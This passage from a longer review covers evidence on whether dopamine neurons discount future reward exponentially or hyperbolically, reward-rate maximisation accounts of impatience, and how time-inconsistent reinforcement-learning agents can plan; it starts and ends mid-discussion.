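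The result is much weaker evidence for a hyperbola. The ordinary exponential had an average BIC of 325.9, which was not reliably worse than that of separate hyperbolic discounting. It was the best model for seven people, more than any other model, while separate hyperbolic discounting was best for only two. These counts understate the support for hyperbolic curves, because the other six models were all hyperbolic and split the remaining 18 people between them. A version of separate discounting that raised the hyperbola's denominator to a power had the lowest average BIC, 321.9.

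The exponential model also values each payment separately, so the experiment mainly supports the idea that rewards are valued separately and then added, whatever the shape of the discount curve. Zarr and colleagues used separate hyperbolas instead of fitting a set of exponential learners because the two predict the same choices. A learner with a timeline of future rewards could add up the same separate values, so these choices cannot show whether a mixture of exponential learners produced them.

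## Do individual dopamine neurons discount exponentially?

Choices show only the combined effect of the processes that produce them, but an electrode can record a single dopamine neuron. If the brain contains a mixture of exponential learners, each neuron's response to a cue should fall exponentially as the delay to reward increases, with some neurons' responses falling faster than others'.

### Four odours

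Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested both predictions in mice. Each trial began when the screens in front of the mouse flashed green. After 1.25 seconds the mouse smelled one of four odours, which signalled whether water would arrive in 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The mouse could expect an odour after the flash, so the neurons' response to the odour should depend mostly on the value it signalled and less on surprise. Trials started 17 to 20 seconds apart whatever the delay, a precaution that Kobayashi and Schultz had also taken with monkeys. The mice began licking later when the odour signalled a longer delay, which shows that they had learned what the odours meant.

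Masset and colleagues made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so they could identify one by checking that it fired just after a flash from an optical fibre. In monkeys, researchers usually have to infer a neuron's type from how it fires. Masset and colleagues identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50, leaving out mainly those that fired little after the odours or whose fitted curve failed to predict new trials. The results therefore describe neurons with a clear discount curve, which may not be all dopamine neurons.

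For each neuron, they fitted two curves to the firing rate shortly after the odour:

response = b + aγ^t

response = b + a/(1 + kt)

Here t is the delay in seconds, so γ is the discount factor per second. The gain a sets the size of the response, and the baseline b accounts for any firing that is the same for every odour. A fixed burst can make an exponential curve look hyperbolic, so including the baseline removes one source of error in the monkey recordings.

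They fitted each curve to half of a neuron's trials and tested it on the other half. The exponential predicted the responses better in most neurons, and its average advantage was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.00002). The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The table shows how much of a reward's value remains at each delay for a neuron with the average discount factor and for neurons one standard deviation above and below it.

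| Delay in seconds | γ = 0.35 | γ = 0.56 | γ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 3.75 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 9.375 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The differences between neurons are large and reliable. When Masset and colleagues estimated γ separately from two halves of the trials, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.93.

The evidence for the exponential shape is weaker, because a hyperbola with an adjustable gain and baseline can closely match an exponential. If a neuron followed the middle column of the table exactly, a hyperbola with k = 1.1 per second would still account for 99.5% of the variation in its four responses. With about 20 trials per odour, data from one neuron can hardly distinguish the curves, so the conclusion depends on the exponential fitting slightly better across many neurons. Those neurons came from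 only eight mice, and the test treated each neuron as independent, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

### The disagreement with the monkey recordings

Kobayashi and Schultz found that a hyperbola described dopamine responses in monkeys better than an exponential. Masset and colleagues object that the monkey study used the response to unannounced juice as its measurement for zero delay. Unexpected rewards produce large responses, partly because they are startling, so that measurement may have been too high compared with the responses to pictures that predicted delayed juice.

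A single inflated response can make a hyperbola fit better than an exponential, even if the neuron discounts exponentially. Suppose a neuron discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per second. Its responses to cues that predict juice in 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds should be 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19 of its response to immediate juice. If surprise raises the response to immediate juice from 1 to 1.5, a hyperbola that starts at 1.5 and has k = 0.36 per second passes within 0.07 of all five points. The best exponential misses the two-second response by about 0.15, and its total squared error is about seven times as large as the hyperbola's.

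This shows only that the monkey result could be an artefact. Refitting the responses to the four pictures without the zero-delay point would show how much the result depends on that point. The objection doesn't affect the monkeys' choices, which a hyperbola also described better than an exponential.

The two species may also differ. In the average mouse neuron, the value of a reward halved in 1.2 seconds, whereas in the monkeys' choices it took about six seconds to halve, counting from a delay of two seconds. The monkeys had also chosen between delayed rewards, while the mice only waited for water. Applying the same analysis to both sets of recordings would remove at least one of these differences. For now, the mouse experiment is the better test of single neurons because it used the same kind of cue for every delay and checked the fits on new trials.

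### The curve the neurons produce together

Masset and colleagues argue that many neurons, each discounting exponentially, could together produce the hyperbola-like discounting seen in behaviour. Whether the combined discounting is a plain hyperbola depends on how the neurons' discount factors are distributed. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.29, gives a hyperbola with k = 1 per second.

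The measured spread was smaller. We can estimate the average curve by assuming that the discount factors follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with the measured mean and standard deviation. The table compares this average curve with a hyperbola and an exponential that match it at one second.

| Delay in seconds | Average of neurons | Hyperbola | Exponential |
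|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The average lies between the two curves and almost exactly matches a q-exponential with q = 0.5 and k = 0.67 per second. This calculation gives every neuron equal weight. If the brain gave more weight to neurons with a high γ, the tail would be longer. The figures for long delays are also uncertain, because a sample of 50 contains few neurons with a γ close to 1.

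### Reading the time of a reward

A single neuron's response does not determine both the size of a reward and its delay. If the neuron's discount factor γ is 0.5 per second, a response of 0.5 could mean a reward of 1 in one second or a reward of 2 in two seconds. A second neuron with a different discount factor resolves the ambiguity. Suppose it has γ = 0.9 and its response is 1.62. The ratio of the two responses is 3.24, which is (0.9/0.5)², so the reward is two seconds away. Its size is therefore 0.5/0.5² = 2.

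The same reasoning extends to any pattern of future rewards. Each neuron's response is a sum of the rewards expected at different times, each weighted by a power of that neuron's γ. The sums for all values of γ form a discrete version of the Laplace transform, which describes a function of time by its totals after weighting by different rates of exponential decay. Inverting the transform recovers the expected reward at each time.

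The inversion is difficult in practice. Masset and colleagues divided the 12 seconds after the odour into 0.1-second steps, so they had more unknowns than neurons. Exponential curves with similar discount factors also look so alike that a little noise in the responses can change the answer greatly. Masset and colleagues therefore used an approximate inverse that penalises large values. They estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials and applied the inverse to the neurons' responses in the other half. They then set any negative predictions to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1.

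The decoded distributions of reward times closely matched the true delays. The predictions became much worse when the researchers shuffled the discount factors among the neurons. Separate exponential discount factors also gave better predictions than one average factor or a set of hyperbolas, except at the shortest delay. The advantage over the hyperbolas is further evidence that neurons discount exponentially, although it comes from the same recordings as the curve fits.

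The test is partly circular because the researchers used the true delays to estimate the discount factors. To address this, they also decoded the responses to the odours using discount factors from a different task. The predictions were still better than with shuffled neurons at the three longer delays. So the responses contain information about when reward will come, but decoding them on a computer doesn't show that the rest of the brain decodes them too.

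### Ramps on a virtual track

In the second task, 13 mice watched a corridor move past them on the screens and got a reward 7.35 seconds after the movement started. They could run on a wheel, but running did not affect the scene. The average firing of 90 dopamine neurons rose during the last few seconds before the reward, although firing rose significantly in only 53 of them. It fell significantly in 32 and showed no significant slope in the other five.

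A TD learner can produce both patterns if neurons with different discount factors use the same estimate of value. Before the reward, the TD error is positive when value grows fast enough to outweigh the discount. Suppose the shared value follows a hyperbola with k = 1 per second, so it is 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1 at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 seconds before the reward. The table shows the errors for three neurons.

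| Seconds before reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The first neuron's error rises, the last one's falls, and the middle one's dips very slightly before rising. Masset and colleagues saw all three patterns. They fitted one value curve shared by all the neurons, and a separate gain, baseline and discount factor for each neuron. The value curve got steeper towards the reward, and the discount factors averaged 0.42 per second with a standard deviation of 0.23. Two of the mice provided 53 of the neurons, and fitting each of these mice separately gave similar results.

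The shared value is an important assumption. If each neuron belonged to a separate TD learner, its value would grow by a factor of exactly 1/γ per second after training, and its error would be zero throughout the approach. But if all neurons shared one value, their responses to the odours would not carry enough information to decode reward times. The researchers account for both tasks with a model in which each learner's estimate of the next value is 90% its own and 10% the average of all the learners. In simulations, this model produces ramps and still allows reward times to be decoded.

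They also tried a model with separate values, in which the mice become more certain of the reward's timing as they approach it. Both models gave nearly the same ranking of the neurons by discount factor. The ranking is therefore fairly secure if the ramps are TD errors, which some researchers dispute. Work continues on how separate the learners can be. *Multi-timescale reward prediction learning dynamics with entangled connectivity* (Harkin, 2026) considers learning at several time scales when the connections between the striatum and the dopamine system are entangled.

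### Does a neuron keep its discount factor?

Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. Neurons with a higher discount factor in one task tended to have a higher one in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45, so rank in one task accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank in the other. Some of the mismatch must come from noise in the estimates. The researchers conclude that the discount factor, or at least its rank among other neurons, may be a property of the cell.

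The ranking of neurons by discount factor could be stable even if the discount factors themselves change. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) investigated this with mice that smelled odours signalling rewards of different sizes or delays. When they removed the longest delay, discount factors tended to fall (the 95% confidence interval for the average fall was 0.01 to 0.34). When they removed the shortest delay, they found no clear change in the opposite direction. The evidence that neurons adjust to the available delays is suggestive but limited.

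The same study found that neurons also differ in how they respond to the size of a reward. *Many Possible Futures* (2025), the Champalimaud Foundation's account of the work, describes some neurons as "optimistic" because they respond more to unexpectedly large rewards, and others as "pessimistic" because they respond more to disappointments. Together, their responses to an odour could indicate both how soon a reward might come and how large it might be. An ordinary TD learner reduces these possibilities to a single average. For example, if an odour is followed by either 1 or 9 drops of water with equal probability, the learner gives it the same value as an odour always followed by 5 drops after the same delay.

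The mice in the two studies also discounted at very different rates. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical discount factor of about 0.9 per second for Sousa's recordings. At that rate a reward takes 6.6 seconds to lose half its value, compared with 1.2 seconds at Masset's average. Adjustment to the longest delay cannot explain the difference, because Sousa's longest delay was six seconds and Masset's was over nine. If neurons discount more slowly when delays are longer, Masset's should have discounted more slowly than Sousa's.

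A neuron's estimated discount factor can depend on how researchers measure its response to an immediate reward. Sousa and colleagues report in their supplement that five neurons had discount factors significantly above 1, as if a later reward were worth more than an earlier one. Three of these neurons had no measurements for a zero-delay odour. When the researchers used the response to a highly unpredictable reward as the zero-delay point, none of the five discount factors was still significantly above 1.

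### Different regions, different rates

Dopamine neurons send fibres to different parts of the striatum, so the spread of discount factors could reflect differences between regions. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Ali Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats with a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. Over delays of 0.6 to 12 seconds, discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum and slowest in the ventral (lower) striatum.

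The regions followed the same order in how far back past rewards affected their dopamine responses. In another task, rats poked their noses into holes for pellets, and the chance of success changed without warning. Dopamine responses to a pellet were smaller after a run of recent successes, as expected of a prediction error. In the dorsolateral striatum, the responses depended mostly on the last few rewards, while in the ventral striatum they reflected a much longer history. Standard TD learning does not require the time scales for past and future rewards to match, because the learning rate and the discount factor can vary independently. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that predicting further ahead may require a longer record of the past.

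These recordings support a range of discount factors, but they are weak evidence about the shape of any one neuron's discount curve, because the fluorescence measures dopamine from many fibres at once. The rat study also used unannounced pellets as its zero-delay point, so Masset's objection to the monkey study applies here.

### A circuit that computes the difference

A discount factor can fit a curve without corresponding to anything in the brain, so Campbell and colleagues looked for a physical basis by stimulating neurons in the striatum and measuring the effect on dopamine. They chose neurons with D1 dopamine receptors in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, because these neurons appear to signal value. The mice had not learned any task, so the researchers could measure how the circuit processes a signal without training.

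The dopamine response matched the TD error at steps without a reward:

γV(t) − V(t−1)

Suppose V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and returns to 0. With γ = 0.9 per step, the result is 0.9 at the start, −0.1 at each step in the middle and −1 at the end. If the circuit computed only the change in V, the result at the middle steps would be zero. In the experiment, dopamine rose at the start of stimulation, settled below its normal level while stimulation continued and dropped further at the end. A model with γ fixed at 1 predicted the responses much worse than one that could use a lower γ.

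The estimated discount factor was 0.53 per second, close to Masset's average of 0.56. Both studies come from the same laboratory at Harvard, but one used artificial stimulation and the other used learned odours. The circuit study suggests that a neuron's discount factor depends on the balance between a fast signal that excites it and a slower one that inhibits it. A stronger inhibitory signal would make the neuron discount faster. If this balance varied between neurons, each could have its own γ.

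The experiment also bears on attempts to make the learning rule itself hyperbolic. Under Alexander and Brown's rule, a constant value V with no reward produces an error of −kV²/r̄, so doubling V quadruples the error. Under the standard rule, the error is (γ − 1)V, so doubling V only doubles the error. Campbell and colleagues found that a linear model, in which doubling the input doubles the response, predicted 81% of the variation in dopamine release on new data. They did not test Alexander and Brown's rule, but the standard rule predicts a good linear fit if these cells' firing is proportional to value.

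The estimates of γ were closer to 1 in the dorsal striatum than in the nucleus accumbens, which would mean slower discounting in the dorsal striatum, although the difference was not statistically significant. This conflicts with the rat recordings, in which Mohebi and colleagues found the fastest discounting in part of the dorsal striatum. Stimulating the circuit may not measure the same thing as presenting a cue for a delayed reward.

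### From neurons to behaviour

If dopamine neurons determine how an animal discounts, their discount factors should be related to its behaviour. Masset and colleagues tested this by fitting an exponential to the mice's lick rates in the first 0.6 seconds after each odour, across the four delays. They compared the fitted discount factor with that of the neuron they were recording. In the two mice with enough neurons for the comparison, the correlations were −0.29 and −0.03, and neither was statistically significant. Licking on the virtual track showed no relationship with the neurons' discount factors either.

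This doesn't rule out a mixture. If behaviour depends on the average of thousands of neurons, a single neuron's discount factor may be a poor predictor of it. Licking is also a poor measure of value, because a mouse that knows the water will take nine seconds has little reason to lick in the first 0.6, even if it values the water highly. The mice never chose between two delayed rewards, so the experiment could not show whether their preferences would have been exponential, hyperbolic or something else.

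Other studies have found closer links to behaviour. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* notes that dopamine responses in Kobayashi and Schultz's monkeys fell with delay at a rate similar to the same animals' discounting in a choice task. The Champalimaud Foundation reports that the combined responses in Sousa's mice could predict how the mice behaved while waiting for a reward. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that the neurons' discount factors caused the behaviour.

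An experiment could test whether a mixture of discount rates controls choice by activating mainly the neurons that discount slowly, or mainly those that discount quickly, while an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. If the mixture does control choice, activating the slow-discounting neurons should make the animal more willing to wait. Campbell and colleagues say that testing their explanation of discounting will require measuring the circuit and behaviour in the same tasks.

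Even a successful test over a few seconds would not explain human choices about money. A neuron with γ = 0.999 per second would discount far more slowly than the average neuron in any of these studies, yet a reward an hour away would keep only 3% of its value and a reward a day away almost none. To value a payment due next month, the brain would have to rescale its discount factors to suit the available delays or represent the distant payment in some other way.

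## Could hyperbolic choices arise without a hyperbolic discount function?

Some behavioural ecologists doubt the premise of the proposals so far, that animals discount along some curve. Most animal experiments repeat the same choice many times, and an animal that simply maximised its reward per minute would then choose as if it discounted hyperbolically.

### Reward per unit of time

Suppose a reward of size r arrives after t seconds, and each trial also takes T seconds of other time, such as eating and waiting for the next trial. An animal that picks this option every time earns r/(t + T) per second. A reward of size v with no delay would earn v/T. The two are equally good when

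v = r/(1 + t/T)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1/T. An animal with 4 seconds of other time per trial would appear to have k = 0.25 per second, and the same animal with 20 seconds would appear to have k = 0.05. The steepness of the curve comes from the spacing of the trials, not from a trait of the animal. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) traces the idea to a 1966 foraging paper, which argued that animals should maximise food per unit of time.

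A rate maximiser also shows preference reversals. The table shows the same choice between 6 and 10 units, but now it repeats forever, with one day between each reward and the next choice. The last column gives the value that an exponential learner with γ = 0.99 per day assigns to always picking that option.

| Option | Reward per day | Exponential value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units in 1 day | 3.00 | 298 |
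| 10 units in 3 days | 2.50 | 246 |
| 6 units in 5 days | 1.00 | 98 |
| 10 units in 7 days | 1.25 | 121 |

The reward rates equal the values that a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives these options, so the rate maximiser switches from the 6 to the 10 in the same way. The exponential learner also switches. An exponential discounter never reverses when choosing between a single pair of rewards, but in a repeated task a quick reward also brings forward all the later ones. Reversals in such a task are therefore compatible with standard TD learning if γ is close to 1.

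Namboodiri and colleagues add the rewards an animal has been getting recently. In their theory, a reward is worth

v = (r − at)/(1 + t/T)

where T is now how far back the animal looks and a is its average reward per second over that time. With T = 10 seconds and a = 0.2, a reward of 10 keeps 40% of its value after a ten-second delay, while a reward of 4 keeps only 25%. People also discount small rewards more steeply than large ones. If the reward of 4 takes more than 20 seconds, its value is negative and the animal should turn it down. A plain hyperbola never falls below zero, so it cannot predict such a refusal.

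### Learning with an average instead of a discount

A TD learner can maximise its reward rate without a discount factor. It keeps a running estimate of its average reward per step, ρ (rho), and subtracts it from every reward:

TD error = r − ρ + V(s′) − V(s)

Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, call the resulting V a relative value. It measures how much more reward the learner will get from a state than it would get on average. Subtracting ρ stops the total from growing without limit in an endless task, as discounting does in the standard rule.

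In the juice example, suppose six steps of rest follow the juice before the next tone. The cycle takes ten steps and yields one reward, so ρ = 0.1. Only differences between relative values matter, so we can set the tone's relative value to zero. The two pauses then have relative values of 0.1 and 0.2, and the juice has 0.3. Relative value rises in a straight line as the juice approaches, because each completed step leaves one less step to wait, and each step is worth the average reward, ρ.

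An exponential learner with γ close to 1 learns roughly the average-reward learner's relative values plus a constant, ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that constant is 10, and the exponential learner values the tone at 10.15 and the juice at 10.46. The difference of 0.31 is close to the average-reward learner's 0.3.

At any single decision, then, the average-reward learner subtracts a fixed amount, ρ, for each second of delay. A hyperbola appears only when the options on offer determine ρ, as they do when an animal faces the same pair of rewards over and over. If the choices vary from trial to trial, no single pair has much effect on ρ, so it stays about the same. This could explain two results that a single fixed discount function cannot both produce. Mazur's pigeons, which met the same pair repeatedly, had slopes above 1 in his test, while the people in Schweighofer's timed task, where the delays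 kept changing, had a slope of about 1.

The average reward also affects how fast an animal should act. Lloyd and Dayan describe a model by Yael Niv and colleagues in which pressing a lever after τ seconds incurs a penalty of a/τ for effort, where a is a constant, and ρτ for lost time. The best τ is √(a/ρ), so an animal should act twice as fast when rewards are four times as plentiful. Niv and colleagues proposed that the slow background level of dopamine signals ρ, while the brief bursts signal the TD error.

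### The pause after the reward

Many experiments seem to rule out rate maximisation. Experimenters often add a longer pause after the smaller reward, so that every trial takes the same time. The larger reward then always gives the higher rate, yet animals often choose the smaller one.

In *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (2013), Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden tested the explanation that their monkeys may have been maximising reward rate while misjudging the pause after each reward. Mikhael, Lai and Gershman report in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (2021) that trials in the standard version of the task lasted 6 seconds and the pause averaged 3 seconds.

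Namboodiri and colleagues describe three experiments. In one, the researchers shuffled which pause went with which option. The monkeys chose as before, so they had apparently not learned which pause belonged to which reward. In another, the researchers added a small reward at the end of every pause, whichever option the monkey had picked. The monkeys then chose the larger reward more often, presumably because the added reward drew their attention to the pause.

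In the remaining experiment, both options had the same pause, which the researchers varied from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys discounted less steeply when the pause was longer, much as k = 1/T implies. But the pause that best fitted their choices was always significantly shorter than the real one.

An underestimate like this can make a rate maximiser look impatient. Suppose a monkey can have 2 drops of juice after 1 second or 3 drops after 2 seconds, and each trial lasts 6 seconds. If it assumes a typical pause of 4.5 seconds for both options, it expects 0.36 drops per second from the smaller reward and 0.46 from the larger, so it takes the larger. If it thinks the pause lasts half a second, it expects 1.33 and 1.20 drops per second respectively, so it takes the smaller reward. A researcher who ignored the pause would conclude that the monkey discounted steeply, with k = 2 per second.

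Mikhael and colleagues explain the underestimate with a theory called rational inattention. Precise timing takes mental effort, which an animal should make only when it brings in more reward. The monkey cannot shorten the pause, so it has little reason to time it well. In the model, the dopamine level represents the average reward and sets the precision of timing. Less dopamine also slows the internal clock, so it counts fewer seconds. The slower clock matters because imprecision alone would only pull each estimate towards a typical interval. With equal weight on the true pause and an expected pause of 3 seconds, a 10-second pause would be underestimated at 6.5 seconds, but a 1-second pause would be overestimated at 2.

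Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that bad timing is the whole explanation, since animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately. They favour Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson's 1996 suggestion that animals fail to connect the pause with their choice because the arrival of a reward triggers learning. This fits the effect of the extra reward, and also an experiment in which monkeys chose the larger reward more often when a shrinking bar on a screen showed them how much of the pause remained.

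If the standard task measures impatience badly, it should predict behaviour poorly elsewhere. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, had four monkeys alternate between the standard choice and a simulated foraging task, deciding when to leave one patch of food for another. The monkeys were more patient when foraging. Equations for the best time to leave, with no adjustable parameters, described their foraging well, while the k from the choice task described it badly. A monkey's patience in one task on a given day did not predict its patience in the other. However, rats have shown similar impatience in both kinds of task, so the result may not hold for every species.

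*Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a 2016 review by Hayden, concludes that the standard tasks may greatly overestimate how steeply animals discount. The evidence in people is less clear, because Seinstra et al. (2017) found that hyperbolic discounting and rate maximisation both described the choices of 81 people well.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Another challenge concerns what dopamine signals. A TD learner predicts forwards, from a cue to the rewards that follow. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that animals instead start from the reward and look back for what might have caused it, and that dopamine signals which events are worth treating as causes.

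Suppose juice comes only after a tone, but only half the tones are followed by juice. The probability that juice follows a tone is then 0.5, and the probability that a tone preceded the juice is 1. An animal can calculate the first probability by multiplying the second by the number of juice deliveries and dividing by the number of tones, so it can learn how often a tone preceded juice and use that to predict juice from a tone.

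In this theory, the animal's memory of a cue fades until the reward comes. A cue long before the reward gets little credit because the animal has partly forgotten it, which can look like discounting. The memory fades more slowly when events are rarer.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, tested a consequence of this. The theory predicts that dopamine will ramp up before a reward when a series of cues leads up to it and memory is short compared with the trial. If memory fades with a time constant of 3 seconds, a cue 9 seconds before the reward keeps 5% of its strength and one 1 second before keeps 72%, so each new cue looks like a better cause than the last. With a time constant of 50 seconds, the two cues keep 84% and 98%, so the later cues add little.

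Nine mice heard an 8-second tone and got sucrose one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed steadily, and the average gap between trials was either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens ramped up only when the gap was short and the pitch changed. The ramps appeared on the first day of that condition and vanished on the first day of the next. Within that condition, ramps tended to be weaker after a longer gap. A second group of mice, trained in a different order, gave the same result. Licking did not explain the ramps. The ramps also depended on the gap in another task, in which mice ran down a virtual corridor for sucrose.

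TD researchers have explained ramps in several ways. Masset and colleagues attributed the ramps on their virtual track to value that curves upward, an explanation Dudhabhate and Costa also mention. Lloyd and Dayan show that a ramp can also come from averaging over many trials. If the part of the brain that predicts reward lacks exact information about when the animal will act, a small error occurs just before each action, and these errors blur into a slope when averaged.

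In *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales* (2020), HyungGoo Kim and colleagues provided direct evidence that dopamine signals a TD error rather than value. When they suddenly moved mice forwards along a virtual track, dopamine rose briefly and fell back, as a TD error should, instead of stepping up to a new level as value would.

A TD account can also accommodate the effect of the gap. If value follows the rate maximiser's hyperbola with T = 8 seconds, it rises by 0.05 between 5 and 4 seconds before the reward and by 0.11 in the last second. With T = 55 seconds, the two increases are 0.016 and 0.018, so there is hardly any ramp. This calculation was made after the results were known, whereas Floeder and colleagues designed their experiment to test the prediction. The TD account also needs an extra assumption, such as better timing when the pitch changes, to explain why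 a steady tone produced no ramp. Floeder and colleagues' own theory does not easily explain reports that ramps weaken as animals repeat a maze.

Lechen Qian and colleagues ran the most direct test of the backward-looking theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of an odour and a reward. The dopamine response to the odour shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different odour signalled them. A TD learner shows the same pattern because unsignalled rewards raise the value of the time between trials, so the odour raises value by less. The causal model of Jeong and colleagues did not reproduce the pattern.

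### Telling the accounts apart

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general rule for comparing explanations of impatience. An agent should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two rates are equal. Only the difference between the rates affects the decision, so slower reward growth has exactly the same effect as steeper discounting. They also note that the risk of dying would justify discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth of those that researchers measure, so other disadvantages of waiting could explain much of the measured impatience.

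Their framework leaves out foraging against a background of other opportunities, but we can extend it. A rate maximiser should collect a growing reward when its growth rate falls to 1/(t + T), which is the discount rate of a hyperbola with k = 1/T. If the reward grows with the square root of time, its growth rate is 1/(2t), and the best time to collect it is t = T. Lengthening T, the other time, from 4 to 16 seconds should therefore make a rate maximiser wait 16 seconds instead of 4. An animal that applied a fixed discount curve of any shape to that reward alone would wait equally long in both cases.

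Dopamine responses to cues are evidence against pure rate maximisation. In Kobayashi and Schultz's experiment, every trial lasted 22 seconds, so each picture led to the same juice in the same total time. An average-reward learner that took this into account would give all the pictures the same relative value, but the responses fell as the delay to the juice grew. If the learner ignored the pause after the juice, relative value would fall linearly with delay, unlike the curves that Masset and colleagues fitted to mouse neurons. Fading memory could explain a curved decline, but a single memory time constant would not explain why neurons declined at such different rates. Discounted prediction with a range of discount factors explains both the curve and the different rates. An animal may therefore discount future reward in its predictions, even if its choices in a repeated task depend heavily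 on reward rate.

Rate maximisation also explains little about a single choice between sums of money months apart, since waiting for one payment doesn't stop a person earning others. And it never leads an animal to abandon a plan. In the repeated choice between 6 units in five days and 10 in seven, a rate maximiser that has waited four days still waits for the 10, because the extra two days bring 4 more units and it would earn only 2.5 in that time at its usual rate of 1.25 per day. A hyperbolic discounter that measures delay from the present takes the 6 at that point.

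## How should an agent act when its discounting makes it change its mind?

A mixture of exponential learners can compute the correct value of any fixed policy for a hyperbolic discounter. The agent still has to choose a policy, and if it always measures delays from the current moment, its later preferences can conflict with its present ones.

### Two roads

On day 0, an agent with k = 1 per day comes to a fork. The open road leads to a junction on day 4, where the agent can choose between 6 units on day 5 and 10 units on day 7. The closed road leads to 9 units on day 7, with no further choice. On day 0, the 6 is worth 6/6 = 1.0, the 10 is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the 9 is worth 9/8 = 1.125. But at the junction, the 6 will be worth 3.0 and the 10 only 2.5.

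| Planner | Road taken | Reward received | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Open | 6 on day 5 | 1.0 |
| Sophisticated | Closed | 9 on day 7 | 1.125 |
| Committed | Open | 10 on day 7 | 1.25 |

The naive planner assumes it will keep to today's plan. It takes the open road to get the 10, changes its mind at the junction and ends up with the 6. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes such an agent as making a new plan at every moment and carrying out only the first step of each.

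The sophisticated planner predicts that it would change its mind on the open road and end up with the 6, so it takes the closed road. The committed planner can bind itself on day 0 to wait for the 10.

All three have the same discount function. The naive planner does worst because it predicts wrongly, valuing the open road at 1.25 but getting 1.0. The sophisticated planner predicts correctly but cannot enforce the plan it likes best. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) points out that an agent can be aware of its bias and still behave suboptimally.

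### Keeping to the first plan

A committed planner looks for the policy with the highest value as judged at the start. This policy generally can't be stationary, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state, because the best choice also depends on how much time has elapsed. If the agent starts at the junction on day 0, it should take the 6, but if it reaches the junction on day 4 of a plan, it should wait for the 10.

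Adding the elapsed time t to the state restores a recursion. Moghimi and colleagues write it in terms of the value of each action a:

Q(s, a, t) = r(s, a) + [D(t+1)/D(t)] × (largest Q(s′, a′, t+1) over actions a′)

When the next state is random, the last term is an average over the possible next states. This method keeps measuring delay from the start, so the agent still prefers the 10 at the junction. If the task ends at a known step, the agent can work backwards from there, or use ordinary Q-learning with a separate table of values for each step.

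Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs much less. Every reward after the immediate one has weight βδ^t, so the later rewards have the same relative weights as under exponential discounting. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proves that the best plan therefore has one special first step and then follows the ordinary exponential optimum forever. If Q_δ is the usual exponential value of an action, the agent should choose its first action by

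(1 − β)r(s, a) + βQ_δ(s, a)

and every later action by Q_δ alone. Eshwar also proves that a form of Q-learning which estimates both quantities converges.

The test case is a shop with room for two items. Each item costs 5 to buy and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to store. When the shop is empty, ordering one item brings an expected 1.8 that day and ordering two brings 0.3, but two is better in the long run (34.50 against 33.75). With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the first-day values are 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 33.75 = 11.4 for one item and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 34.50 = 10.6 for two. So the best plan is to order one item today and fill the shop every day from tomorrow.

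An agent that replans every morning treats each day as the first, so it never fills the shop. This naive behaviour is a stationary policy, which the agent can learn with the same algorithm by always using the first-step rule. But it is not the best plan under the agent's preferences on any day.

### An agreement between selves

When an agent cannot commit to its future actions, economists usually follow Strotz and treat the agent at each moment as a separate player. A policy is an equilibrium if no present self would gain by deviating from it for one step, given that all later selves follow it. *Who Are I* (2021) regards such a policy as the rational choice for an agent that foresees its inconsistency and has no useful way to commit.

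If a task has a last decision, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards from it, as the sophisticated planner did from the junction. An endless task has no last decision, and an equilibrium may require the agent to choose at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two states, A and B. In B, the agent collects 17 and returns to A. In A, it can either collect nothing and move to B for certain, or collect 2 and have only a half chance of moving to B.

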